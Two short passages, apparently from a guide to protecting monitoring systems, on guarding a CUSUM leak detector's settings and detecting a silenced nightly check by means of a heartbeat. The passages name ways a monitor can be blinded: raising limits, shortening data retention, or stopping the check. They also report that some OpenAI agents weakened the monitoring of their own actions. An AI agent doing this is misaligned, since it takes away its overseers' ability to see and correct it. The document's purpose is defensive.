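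The settings need the same protection as the data. Raising the CUSUM's limit or shortening the storage period can hide a leak, just as changing the readings can. An agent that repairs the shop's programs shouldn't have permission to change alarm limits, stop data collection or edit the change log. The risk can come from a company's own agents as well as outside attackers. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own actions.

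An intruder may find it easiest to stop the nightly check from running. A memoryless checker can't notice that it didn't run last night, and engineers who hear from it only when something is wrong won't notice either. The checker should send a verdict every night, even if it is only "normal", and a separate program on another machine should alert an engineer if the verdict doesn't arrive.
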